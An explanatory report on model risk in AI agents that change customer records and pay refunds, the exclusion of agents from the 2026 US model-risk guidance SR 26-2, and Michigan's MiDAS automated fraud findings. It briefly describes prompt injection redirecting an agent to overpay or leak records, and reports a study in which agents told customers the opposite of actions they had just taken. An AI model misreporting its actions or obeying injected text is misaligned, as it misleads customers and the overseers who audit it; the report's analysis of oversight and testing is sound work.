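# Model risk in AI systems that act on customer records, send messages and make decisions without human review

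## Model risk, and what an AI agent adds to it

Model risk is the potential for harm from basing decisions on a model that is wrong, or from misusing one that is sound. The term comes from banking, where models estimate how likely a borrower is to default, how much a portfolio could lose in a bad week, or which card payments look fraudulent. Traditionally, the model produces a number, and a person or a fixed procedure that people wrote in advance determines what happens next.

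An AI agent is an AI system that chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools. A customer-service agent might look up an account, correct an address, issue a refund and write to the customer. Its mistakes can alter an account or reach a customer before anyone at the firm has looked at them.

### From a score to a decision

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which does not cover agents, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. A credit scorecard is a simple example. The lender assigns points to facts from an application, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, and adds them up to get a score. Records of earlier borrowers link each score to a chance of default. If 4% of earlier borrowers who scored 640 failed to repay,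 a lender that tolerates a default rate of up to 5% will lend to an applicant with that score.

The estimate may be wrong. If the lender fitted its scorecard to borrowers from years of steady employment, the true default rate at 640 may turn out to be 9% in a recession. Or the estimate may be right for the people it describes, but the lender applies it to others, such as by using a scorecard for salaried staff on market traders with irregular incomes. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, includes both failures in its definition of model risk. The glossary of its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), released for consultation in June, defines model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on "incorrect or misused models".

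Either way, the number causes harm only when the lender acts on it. Much of traditional control relies on the time between the model producing the number and the lender acting on it. An underwriter can ask for payslips, and a manager can override the cut-off. Validation, the independent testing of whether a model works as intended and where its limits lie, can compare a year of predicted defaults with the actual ones.

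A lender can act on credit scores without human review even if it doesn't use an agent. It can connect the scorecard to a rule that rejects every application above 5%, with nobody reviewing the rejections. The scorecard and rule together are then an acting system, which means any system, AI or rule-based, whose output takes effect without a person approving it first. According to the Financial Stability Board, several banks have built machine-learning models to approve or decline applications for credit cards and car loans. Those are also acting systems wherever no one approves the decision first.

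An automated scorecard still does only one thing, which the lender fixed beforehand. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues at the consultancy Deloitte say agents differ in three ways: they work out their own approach to a goal, they connect to tools, data and other agents, and they run with little or no supervision.

An agent affects customers in three ways. It changes records, such as the phone number on an account. It sends messages, such as an email telling a customer that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday. It also makes operational decisions, such as refusing a refund request.

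It is hard to tell how many firms let agents act without human review. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those, or about 58% of all the firms, gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. But autonomy, meaning how far a system proceeds without a person's approval, comes in degrees, and the figures are not specific to agents that touch customer accounts. Retailers appear far more cautious. *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions*, published in July 2026 by the payments news outlet PYMNTS, reports that 90% of them limited agents to retrieving information and did not let them execute anything.

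### One request, step by step

A customer might write to a bank to ask for a new card and a refund of a £12 late fee. The customer has moved house, but the bank posted a replacement card to the old address, so the customer had no card to pay with and was charged the fee.

The bank's agent consists of a language model and some ordinary software around it. The model only produces text. The software turns some of that text into commands to the bank's systems, then feeds the replies back to the model as more text, and the loop runs until the model produces a final answer. The request passes through it like this:

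1. *Read the message.* The model receives the customer's words together with the bank's instructions and a list of available tools. It may mistake the old address for the new one. Nothing has happened to the customer yet. (A message can also carry text that an attacker wrote to redirect the agent. Security researchers call it prompt injection when the system reads such text as data but obeys it as an instruction.)

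2. *Look up the account.* The software queries the customer database. If the model supplied the wrong account number, a stranger's record comes back. No record has changed, but one error has already taken effect: the agent has opened a file it had no reason to open, and the stranger's details now sit in the text from which it will compose its reply.

3. *Choose a tool.* The model picks "change address", "issue card" or "refund fee" from its list and fills in the values. A wrong choice is still only a line of text. A check here, by a person or by another program, costs a delay and little else.

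4. *Call the tool with credentials.* The software sends the command under the agent's credentials, the equivalent of a staff login. The bank's system checks that these credentials allow an address change. It has no means of checking that the customer wanted this one. Here the error from the first step takes full effect: the bank confirms the old address as the current one, and the card goes there again.

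5. *Read the result.* The system returns a confirmation, an error message or nothing at all. If the refund went through but the confirmation got lost, the model may treat the refund as failed and call the tool a second time. The misreading does no damage until that second call, which pays the customer another £12.

6. *Write to the customer.* The agent reports that the card is on its way to the new address. This error takes effect when the message leaves the bank, because the customer now has no reason to chase the card. A stranger's details from the second step can leave in the same message. Goss and colleagues describe a leak of this sort, in which a customer-service agent recalls personal information from an earlier case and shares it with another customer.

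The misread address, harmless at first, caused harm at the fourth step without any other failure. The database, the credentials and the card printer all worked as designed.

The Financial Stability Board points out that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes a short task of six steps without error 94% of the time (0.99 to the power of 6) and a task of a hundred steps only 37% of the time. Real steps are not independent, because agents sometimes catch their own mistakes, which improves the odds, and a single misreading can spoil every step after it. Still, a high success rate on single steps is weak evidence of success on whole tasks.

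Agents therefore need different testing. A tester can check a scorecard by comparing a predicted default rate with the actual one, but testing an agent means examining all the steps it takes, which may differ from one run to the next. One institution in the FSB's draft is starting with simple operational tasks and keeps its agents away from customers altogether. It tests them on the full range of tasks they have permission to execute and repeats the tests at different times to look for deviations. Its staff also try to push the agents into forbidden actions, for example to see whether they would try to access financial accounts.

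Test results can also stop being valid even if the model stays the same. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning from the FSB's final report, published on October 15, that agents' capabilities can change "if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts". If the bank in the example gives its agent a "close account" tool, the language model is still the one the bank tested last month, but a misread message can now lead the agent to close a customer's account.

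### Instructions, permissions and the power to stop

People discussing whether an agent is under control often fail to distinguish between what the firm tells it to do, what its permissions allow, and who can stop it.

A bank might instruct its agent to refund fees of up to £25. The model reads that instruction as text, along with the rest of its input, and usually follows it. A permission is what a system's credentials technically allow it to read, change, send or delete, regardless of its instructions. If the agent's credentials cover refunds of any size, a £250 refund will go through whenever the model produces the command. A £25 limit inside the payment system would block that refund, however the model had arrived at the figure.

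The principle of least privilege is to give a system only the permissions its task needs. Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren't ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks an order's delivery status, which needs shipping information but would need further permission to change the address or authorise another purchase. Credentials can also expire when the task ends. The principle matters even for unimportant tasks. The Financial Stability Board notes that an agent doing such a task may have access to a large amount of sensitive data, and can then do significant harm if it exceeds its limits.

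Least privilege cannot prevent every error, though. In the example, the bank could have prevented the look-up of a stranger's account by limiting the agent's access to the account of the logged-in customer, but this would not have prevented the wrong address. An agent whose job includes changing addresses needs permission to change them, and that permission allows it to enter a wrong address as well as a right one.

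A human in the loop reviews and approves each action before it takes effect. The FSB's draft suggests this where accuracy matters more than speed, as in approving a health insurance claim. The draft also describes a large bank where an agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to catch them, and the fraud team approves every rule before it goes live. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Because the team must approve each rule, the agent is not an acting system when it proposes them.

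A human on the loop watches the system as it runs and can step in. The FSB's example is a chatbot that handles routine enquiries alone and alerts staff when a customer seems frustrated. An employee in this position might see the wrong address on a dashboard, though whether that helps depends on how soon the card goes out.

Having a person approve every action is probably the safer choice for a small number of weighty decisions. Goss and colleagues object that a person at every step could defeat the purpose of having an agent. They also warn that employees may come to trust its output too much and rubber-stamp it, especially when volumes are high. Someone who approves four hundred actions a day is not really reviewing them, so the FSB advises firms to investigate when staff consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. Monitoring agents without approving each action is also difficult,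 because people cannot realistically follow agents' decisions in real time as their use grows.

The usual compromise is to require approval for only some actions. The FSB's June draft gave the example of transactions above a certain value. In the final version, the FSB asked firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Firms taking this approach set autonomy for each action rather than for the agent as a whole, so the same agent might look up accounts and refund £12 without approval but wait for a person before refunding £250.

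The FSB also changed its position on treating agents like employees. Its draft advised firms to adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees", and Goss and colleagues likewise want banks to treat them as accountable actors, similar to human staff. The FSB dropped the phrase from the final guidance and warned instead that agents "do not reason like humans", as CNA reports. The comparison with staff does hold for identity, because a firm can trace what each agent did if each has its own login. It fails where a firm relies on staff, without saying so, to notice that something is odd, such as a card being sent back to the address the customer complained about.

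How much this oversight matters for a given action depends on the action's reversibility, meaning whether, how fast and at what cost someone can undo it. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Singapore's framework for agents has firms weigh reversibility before deployment, alongside access to sensitive data and the level of autonomy. In the example, a clerk can restore the address in a minute if the system kept the earlier value. The card takes days to replace, and a stranger may have the first one. The bank can correct its message but cannot unsend it. A wrongly refused refund is easy to reverse in principle, but somebody has to notice the error first, and that will often be left to the customer.

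Firms record such facts in a risk inventory, a register of their models and AI systems with the information needed to rate and control each one. The FSB's draft lists typical contents: approved and prohibited uses, data sources, dependencies on other systems, test findings and the people responsible. That would be adequate for a scorecard, but some banks that run agents also record the tools each agent can access and the guardrails around it. Where several departments reuse the same agent, some of these banks keep an entry for the agent itself, with its permitted uses and known risks, in addition to the entry for each use.

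## The 2026 US guidance on model risk, which leaves agents out

In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, issued a letter known to bankers as SR 11-7. Banks' practice of listing, rating and testing their models owes much to this letter. Supervisors around the world later issued similar guidance, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy CRA.

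On April 17, 2026, the two supervisors and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps most of the older method but leaves more to each bank's judgement. Its third footnote excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and agentic AI, so a bank that runs a refund agent has to work out for itself how much of the method still applies.

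### What counts as a model

A method counts as a model under the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 only if it is complex and uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. The 2011 definition did not require complexity and also included methods based on mathematical theories, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The definition now excludes simple arithmetic, such as a sum in a spreadsheet. It also excludes deterministic rule-based processes, which always give the same answer to the same input, unless they are based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

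A bank could decide on fee refunds by estimating how likely each customer is to leave after a refusal and paying when the chance is high. It could instead apply a fixed rule, such as one refund a year of up to $25, or hand the decision to an agent. Only the estimate is likely to count as a model under SR 26-2, although all three methods can refuse the same customer the same refund without anyone at the bank looking at the case. CRA warns that leaving a tool out of the definition does not remove its risk.

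The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in total assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many models or unusually complex ones. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies state that non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism. They may still act if a bank manages model risk so poorly that it breaks the law or engages in unsafe or unsound practices.

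### How a bank rates and tests a model

Under SR 26-2, a model's rating depends on its inherent risk, its exposure and its purpose. Inherent risk comes from the model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the portfolio the model affects. Purpose is a matter of judgement, and models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally rank higher.

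Exposure and purpose together determine materiality, or how much the model matters to the bank. Suppose a bank uses a scorecard for $2 billion of card lending and another model to forecast how many people will phone its call centre next week. The call forecast may be more complex and less accurate, but if it fails, callers just wait longer. The bank could deem it immaterial, keep it on a list, and check occasionally that nobody is using it for something more important. The scorecard warrants much closer oversight, including rigorous validation.

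Validators assess a model's conceptual soundness by asking whether its design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. For a credit scorecard, they might ask why the developers chose income and missed payments as inputs, and whether the borrowers in the data resemble today's applicants.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. One form of it, back-testing, uses a period that the developers did not use to build the model. If the scorecard gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, the bank should expect about 400 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be the square root of 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 20, so the count would fall between roughly 360 and 440 about 95% of the time. A count of 520 would be very unlikely if the 4% estimate were right. But a recession can make many borrowers default at once, so a careful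 validator would allow a wider range.

Staff continue to monitor a model after it goes into use, looking for changes in products, customers, data or markets that could make it less accurate. The 2011 guidance, which the FDIC adopted in 2017, told banks to review each model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 lets the timing vary with the model. The 2011 guidance also told banks to study overrides, cases where staff ignored or reversed the model's output, because frequent overrides often mean that the model needs revision.

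All of this depends on what the agencies call effective challenge, which is critical analysis by experts. These experts must be independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

Finally, the bank keeps an inventory. The 2011 guidance suggested much the same contents as the FSB's draft, along with the dates of each model's last update and its validation. SR 26-2 is less specific and describes an effective inventory as one with enough information to understand the risks of each model and of the models in aggregate. Aggregate risk matters because models that share data or assumptions can all go wrong at once.

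### What footnote 3 excludes

The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models because they "are novel and rapidly evolving". They say a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool, process or system that the guidance does not cover. This applies to both a fixed refund rule and a refund agent. The guidance does cover traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

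Agents often contain traditional models, as CRA notes, so the guidance can cover only part of a system. If a refund agent looks up a fraud score before it pays, the guidance covers the score but not the agent that acts on it. The bank could validate the score thoroughly without testing whether the agent interprets it correctly.

According to *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026), developers are already building agents to help with model risk work. When a bank uses one to help validate a scorecard, the guidance covers the scorecard but not the agent.

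### Applying the guidance to a refund agent

Suppose a US bank uses an agent only to read customers' fee refund requests and pay those that the bank's policy allows, up to $25 each, without a person's approval. The table compares this agent with the scorecard.

| Part of the guidance | Credit scorecard | Refund agent | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Estimates the chance of default | Pays or refuses a refund | No |
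| Inherent risk | Poor data, doubtful assumptions | The same, plus free text from customers and attackers | With changes |
| Exposure | $2 billion of lending | Whatever the agent's credentials can reach | Not if measured by portfolio size |
| Purpose | Managing credit risk | Customer service, which would rank low | With changes |
| Conceptual soundness | Formula, variables and data | Language model, instructions, tools and software together | With changes |
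| Outcomes analysis | Predicted against actual defaults | Payments and refusals against the bank's policy | Back-testing fails, but other comparisons can work |
| Monitoring | Periodic reports | Frequent checks, and a new test when tools or permissions change | With changes |
| Effective challenge | Independent experts in credit models | Independent experts who also know security and operations | Yes |
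| Inventory | Purpose, inputs, outputs, people responsible | The same, plus tools and permissions | Yes, with more fields |

The definition doesn't fit agents because their actions aren't estimates. In the 2011 guidance, a model had an input component, a processing component that turned the inputs into estimates, and a reporting component that put the estimates into a form the business could use. None of these components carries out an action such as a payment. An estimate can also be close enough to be useful, as when a bank predicts a default rate of 4.1% and the actual rate is 4%, but a refund to the wrong customer is simply wrong. The bank could make the agent more like a model by having it state the probability that a refund is due, but validators would then be testing the probability and not the payment.

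The guidance could mislead a bank most on exposure, because the value of the agent's past refunds doesn't show how much harm a mistake or an attack could cause. If the agent pays 2,000 refunds a week, averaging $15 each, it pays out about $1.6 million a year, less than a thousandth of the scorecard's $2 billion. Its purpose ranks low too, because it doesn't help the bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage a financial risk. A bank could reasonably conclude that the agent is immaterial. But the agent's credentials may allow it to open every customer's account and pay refunds of any size. In that case, a misread message could lead it to pay $2,500 when the customer was owed $25, and an attacker's message could lead it to reveal other people's records.

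The agencies mention portfolio size only as an example, so a bank can measure exposure by what the agent's credentials permit. If the payment system itself blocks refunds above $25 and stops the agent after 500 refunds a day, the agent can wrongly pay out at most $12,500 a day. The bank can also count the customer records the agent can reach, although the cost of exposing each record is harder to estimate.

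SR 26-2 also narrows the definition of model risk to the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 guidance mentioned damage to a bank's reputation. CRA responds that banks still need to weigh non-financial consequences, and points out that failures in fair lending or money-laundering controls often bring legal trouble before financial loss. The narrower definition is a poor guide for an agent that handles customer records, because a customer whose details reach a stranger is harmed even if the bank loses no money.

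#### Testing the whole system

To assess an agent's conceptual soundness, validators have to examine the language model together with the software around it, which engineers call the harness. The harness determines what information the model receives, which tools it can call and whether anything checks its actions. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) measured how much the harness matters in a simulated retail bank. Four language models, small enough for a bank to run on its own computers, each worked through 156 cases in each of five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 runs. The bank's rules paraphrased EU law on matters such as consumer credit and data protection. A program scored each run by the actions the agent took and the messages it sent.

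Averaged over the four models, the share of correct cases varied little across the five harnesses, from 87.3% to 92.1%. But one model got 82.1% right when it had to search for the bank's policy, and 93.6% when a second copy of the model reviewed each action and message. It was the worst of the four models in the search harness and the best in the review harness. Another model did about equally well in all five. The evidence that harnesses affect some models more than others fell just short of statistical significance, so the ranking matters less than the warning that a test result from one harness may not hold in another. On fee refunds, the share of correct cases ranged from 87% to 96% depending on the harness.

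Validators of traditional models also test extreme inputs to see where a model breaks down. For a scorecard, extremes such as very high incomes or very large debts are fairly easy to list, but a refund agent accepts anything a customer can write. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that analysts generally cannot list the dangerous scenarios for agents in advance. If so, testing alone cannot justify broad permissions, and a hard limit in the payment system is more useful than another hundred test messages.

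#### Finding an outcome to compare with

Back-testing needs an outcome that eventually shows whether the model was right. With a loan, the bank can wait to see whether the borrower repays or defaults. When an agent refuses a refund, there may be no later event that shows whether the refusal was correct. Credit scorecards have a similar but smaller problem, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, though it does learn whether those it accepted did.

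The bank can instead compare each decision with its own policy, without waiting a year. Huyut's experiment worked this way, using cases whose correct action was known in advance. The method suits a clear rule like the $25 limit, but works less well for a policy of refunding customers who have a good reason, because two experienced employees might disagree about what counts as one.

What validators find also depends on which record they read. In 26% of the violations in Huyut's experiment, the agent sent the customer a message denying the action it had just taken. A validator who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. Huyut calls the figure exploratory, and it rests on the judgement of two language models, with a human check. Still, it is a strong reason to test agents from the log of their actions.

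#### Monitoring, challenge and the inventory

A scorecard usually becomes less accurate because the world changes around it. An agent can also change because the bank or a supplier alters it. Besides the new tools and prompts that the FSB warned about, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists updates to the underlying model and changes of credentials. A bank therefore needs to repeat its tests after such changes as well as on fixed dates. It also needs to check the agent more often, because at 2,000 refunds a week the agent would pay more than 8,000 refunds between monthly reports.

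Without human review, the bank loses the evidence that overrides provide. When an underwriter overrides a scorecard, the bank learns something about the scorecard. If nobody approves the agent's refunds, nobody overrides them, and the lack of overrides could be mistaken for success. Complaints and reversed payments are the nearest substitutes, but they depend on somebody noticing the error, and a customer who receives too much money may not complain.

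Effective challenge needs the least change to apply to agents. A refund agent needs review by independent experts at least as much as a scorecard does, and those experts need enough authority to take away a tool or reduce a permission. Software can help them, but it cannot fully replace their independence. In Huyut's experiment, having a copy of the model review the agent cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the agent refuse more legitimate requests. But on the rule that lets customers withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days, the agents got 66.7% of cases right with or without the reviewer. Huyut thinks the reviewer probably made the same mistakes with dates as the agent.

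The inventory needs more detail but remains useful. *Recursive Governance* (2026) observes that a bank can know a traditional model's inputs, transformations and outputs when it registers the model. An agent's behavior also depends on the documents it retrieves, the tools it calls and any other agents it delegates work to, so its inventory entry can be out of date within days. The concept of aggregate risk also applies well to agents. If a bank's refund agent and address-change agent run on the same language model, one update from the supplier could make both worse at once.

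### The dispute over the exclusion

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the exclusion shortly after the agencies issued the guidance. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) said that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technologies like AI may require a different approach. She expects banks' other risk management practices to support the adoption of agents in the meantime. CRA is sympathetic, arguing that simply telling banks that the same principles apply would have given them little practical help.

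Critics reply that the agencies removed the main framework when banks were starting to need one. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) notes that the primary US framework for governing banks' models now excludes the agents entering consumer-facing financial systems. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* reports that many institutions struggle to identify which agents they are running and what those agents are allowed to do, and argues that the exclusion has made this worse.

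The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the agencies were right to remove the SR 11-7 framework, because it did not fit language models and applying it rigidly to them was creating uncertainty and slowing careful deployment. The danger, in its view, is that they put nothing in its place. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. When several agents work together and each one's output becomes the next one's input, it is much less clear who is responsible for a bad decision.

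The comparison with the refund agent supports this middle position. The guidance's definition of a model and its use of portfolio size do not suit agents, and banks that applied them mechanically could have classified dangerous agents as immaterial. But by leaving agents out, the agencies also excluded them from effective challenge and the inventory, both of which would have worked for agents with modest changes. The agencies could also have defined models more broadly. Canada's guideline, as CRA describes it, treats almost any algorithm that turns data into an output as a model.

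Banks still face scrutiny despite the exclusion. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, calls the footnote "not a reprieve", since other laws and existing expectations still apply. By June, examiners were asking banks about controls such as kill switches, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, all three agencies were asking what limits banks place on agents, how they approve and monitor agents' actions, and whether they can audit agents' decisions and shut them down, as Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports. These conversations may improve practice at the bank under examination, but they are private, so they don't give other banks a standard to work from.

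In *Model Risk Management* (2026), its bulletin announcing the new guidance, the OCC said the agencies planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request is only a first step, since it invites comments and imposes no rules. In early December, more than seven months later, there was no sign that the agencies had issued it.

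The agencies have acted on related subjects. In September, they proposed new guidance on the risks of relying on outside suppliers. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* describes the proposal as an attempt to make oversight less uniform and prescriptive. In late November, the FDIC alone asked for comments on how it examines banks' technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the request includes agentic AI among the emerging threats, but it concerns technology examinations rather than model risk. The closest thing to a replacement so far is a framework for examiners, mainly covering generative and agentic systems, that the OCC (2026) published in November.

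## Michigan's automated fraud findings, 2013 to 2015

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to decide whether people who had claimed unemployment benefits had committed fraud. MiDAS could flag a case, send the claimant questions, make the finding, set a penalty and start collecting the money, all without an employee looking at the file.

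MiDAS followed "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency wrote and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, turned into software. It did not learn from data, and a federal judge described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The most detailed account of how it worked is the judge's December 2020 ruling, *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan), in a lawsuit that five claimants brought against contractors and officials.

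Michigan built the system after the 2008 financial crisis. State unemployment had peaked at 15.3%, and falling revenue led to $3 billion in spending cuts, according to the University of Michigan's STPP (2024), a science and technology policy program. A consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because doing so seemed too punitive. CSG also recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed. But the state's request for bids, which CSG helped develop, called for software that could decide cases "without staff intervention", as the same court noted in its 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

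### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

A case began when MiDAS found a discrepancy between the wages an employer had paid and the benefits a person had claimed. The system then sent a questionnaire by post or put it in the person's online account. People had 10 days to answer if they used the online account and 14 if they used paper.

If a claimant did not answer the multiple-choice form in time, MiDAS recorded that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. For claimants who did answer, certain choices led to a finding of intentional fraud even if they also indicated that the mistake was not deliberate. MiDAS made these findings without any means of assessing intent.

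The agency's new questionnaire made people less likely to reply because, unlike the older one, it did not set out the facts behind the suspicion or warn that a failure to reply would count as fraud. Many of the people under suspicion had also stopped claiming benefits months or years earlier, so they had little reason to check an old account, and some had moved.

MiDAS usually made its findings at night and then sent three notices. In the first, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid. In the second, which had the same title and form number, it accused the person of misleading the agency. In the third, it demanded the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Anyone who did not appeal within 30 days received a demand for payment with interest. If the person still did not pay, MiDAS had the tax authorities intercept their tax refunds, and if that was not enough,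 the agency took money from their wages.

#### Spreading income over weeks

Some of the discrepancies came from how the agency estimated weekly wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but entitlement to benefits depends on what a person earned in a particular week. When the agency had no weekly figures, it divided the quarter's wages evenly across the weeks, a practice called income spreading.

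Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and claims benefits for the remaining eight. Spreading the wages evenly across the quarter gives $500 a week. The worker then appears to have had a job all quarter and to have hidden it in eight weekly reports, although all eight were true.

One plaintiff, Khadija Cole, received a notice stating that she had earned $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. The agency put the overpayment at $362 a week, or $4,706, and added a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in an agreement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so her case does not show that the system accused an innocent person. The identical weekly figures are still good evidence of spreading, a practice the judge later likened to "falsified evidence".

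### The error rates at their source

The error rate usually quoted for MiDAS is 93%, sometimes contrasted with 44% for cases in which staff took part. The two figures come from different stages of the state's review.

The 93% was an interim result. The Associated Press (2017) reported in January that the state had reviewed 22,427 cases and overturned the fraud finding in 20,965. The 44% comes from the completed review, which the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) announced in August. By then the reversal rate for cases the computer had decided alone was 85%. If the final total includes the first batch, the state reversed about 74% of the computer-only cases it reviewed later.

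| Stage of the review | Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, January 2017 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Interim, May 2017 | Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final, August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final, August 2017 | Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The fair comparison is therefore between 85% and 44%. Together, the final figures imply that the state reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. They exclude 4,955 cases already resolved through appeals.

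The source of the 93% figure is also unclear. In 2019, a federal appeals court attributed it to Michigan's Auditor General. According to the district court, the plaintiffs' lawyer later conceded that the state had never produced such a report and that the number came from news articles. The Auditor General did publish a similar finding in a February 2016 audit. The Associated Press reported that, according to the audit, judges had upheld only 8% of the computer's fraud findings on appeal, dismissed 64% and sent 22% back to the agency. These results are worrying, but they may not represent all the fraud findings, because people who appeal are not a random sample of the accused.

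A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. In most of the reversed cases, according to the Talent Investment Agency, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. MiDAS often identified real overpayments but wrongly attributed them to fraud, and the fraud findings brought the heavy penalties.

### What staff involvement changed

The drop from 85% to 44% suggests that human review helped, perhaps a great deal. But nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, and there are several reasons to think the groups differed in other ways.

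The staff cases also involved contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Some of the improvement may therefore have come from hearing the claimant's side, which a program could also have waited for, rather than from an employee's judgement. Investigators may also have received cases with stronger evidence, which would have led to fewer reversals whatever they did. If they instead received the doubtful cases, the comparison understates how much they helped. The agency could have found out by sending a random sample of flagged cases to examiners and comparing the results.

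Even the division between cases with and without staff involvement is uncertain. The agency counted roughly 28,000 cases with staff involvement in May 2017 but only 22,589 in August, and it did not explain the difference in either announcement. Individual files were also ambiguous. The word "batch" beside a step meant that the system had carried it out. In the case of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, an agency witness said that an examiner had made the fraud findings, but the district court saw "batch" beside each of the final steps, which had taken place within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

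The error rate was 44% even when an investigator had handled the case, so having a person involved was not much of a safeguard. The main reason was that staff worked from the same logic trees as the computer, which required a finding of fraud when a claimant did not reply.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the staff-group reversals up to May to findings based on wages averaged over a quarter, a method the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. All other reasons account for reversals in about 1,900 of the 14,454 cases reviewed, or 13%. An examiner who accepted the averaged wages would repeat the computer's mistake, much as the reviewing model in Huyut's experiment seems to have repeated the agent's mistakes with dates. A person asked to approve an action needs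 evidence that the system did not produce, such as a weekly payslip, and the authority to reject the system's rule.

Employee involvement sometimes did little to protect claimants. In the file of another plaintiff, Michelle Davison, employees' names appear beside nearly every step. The agency mailed her questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived, and its first decision came back as undeliverable. She phoned in December 2014 with a new address, but nobody resent the questionnaire. Less than three weeks later, the agency issued another fraud finding against her. She won her appeal in 2017.

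Automation made a bad policy worse. The agency had treated a failure to respond as fraud before it hired FAST, as the court acknowledged in its 2022 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration*. But the older system required human discretion, which limited how often and how quickly the agency could apply the policy, while MiDAS could apply it to thousands of people overnight.

### Harm, lawsuits and refunds

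The final review covered cases against 49,910 people. Those who had done nothing wrong could wait years for a correction, even if they responded promptly. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested in time. The agency took his tax refund the following June, before resolving his protest. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been eligible for every payment, and it later returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022).

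The backlog of appeals awaiting a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to the state audit reported by FOX 17 (2016).

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had repeatedly advised against using the logic trees for fraud. The director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, turned off the automatic findings in August 2015 after employees told her that the system was treating matters such as late filing as fraud. In November, the Department of Labor formally found that the practice had violated federal regulations. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

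In August 2017, the state said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. That figure understates the harm, because a refund returns only what the agency had collected. Of the staff-group findings the agency had reversed by May, only 13% led to a refund, since in many cases it had collected nothing towards the penalty. The people who got no refund had still spent months or years with a fraud finding and a large debt against their names. Some people, including three of the five plaintiffs, listed these debts when they went through bankruptcy, although the debts did not necessarily cause it.

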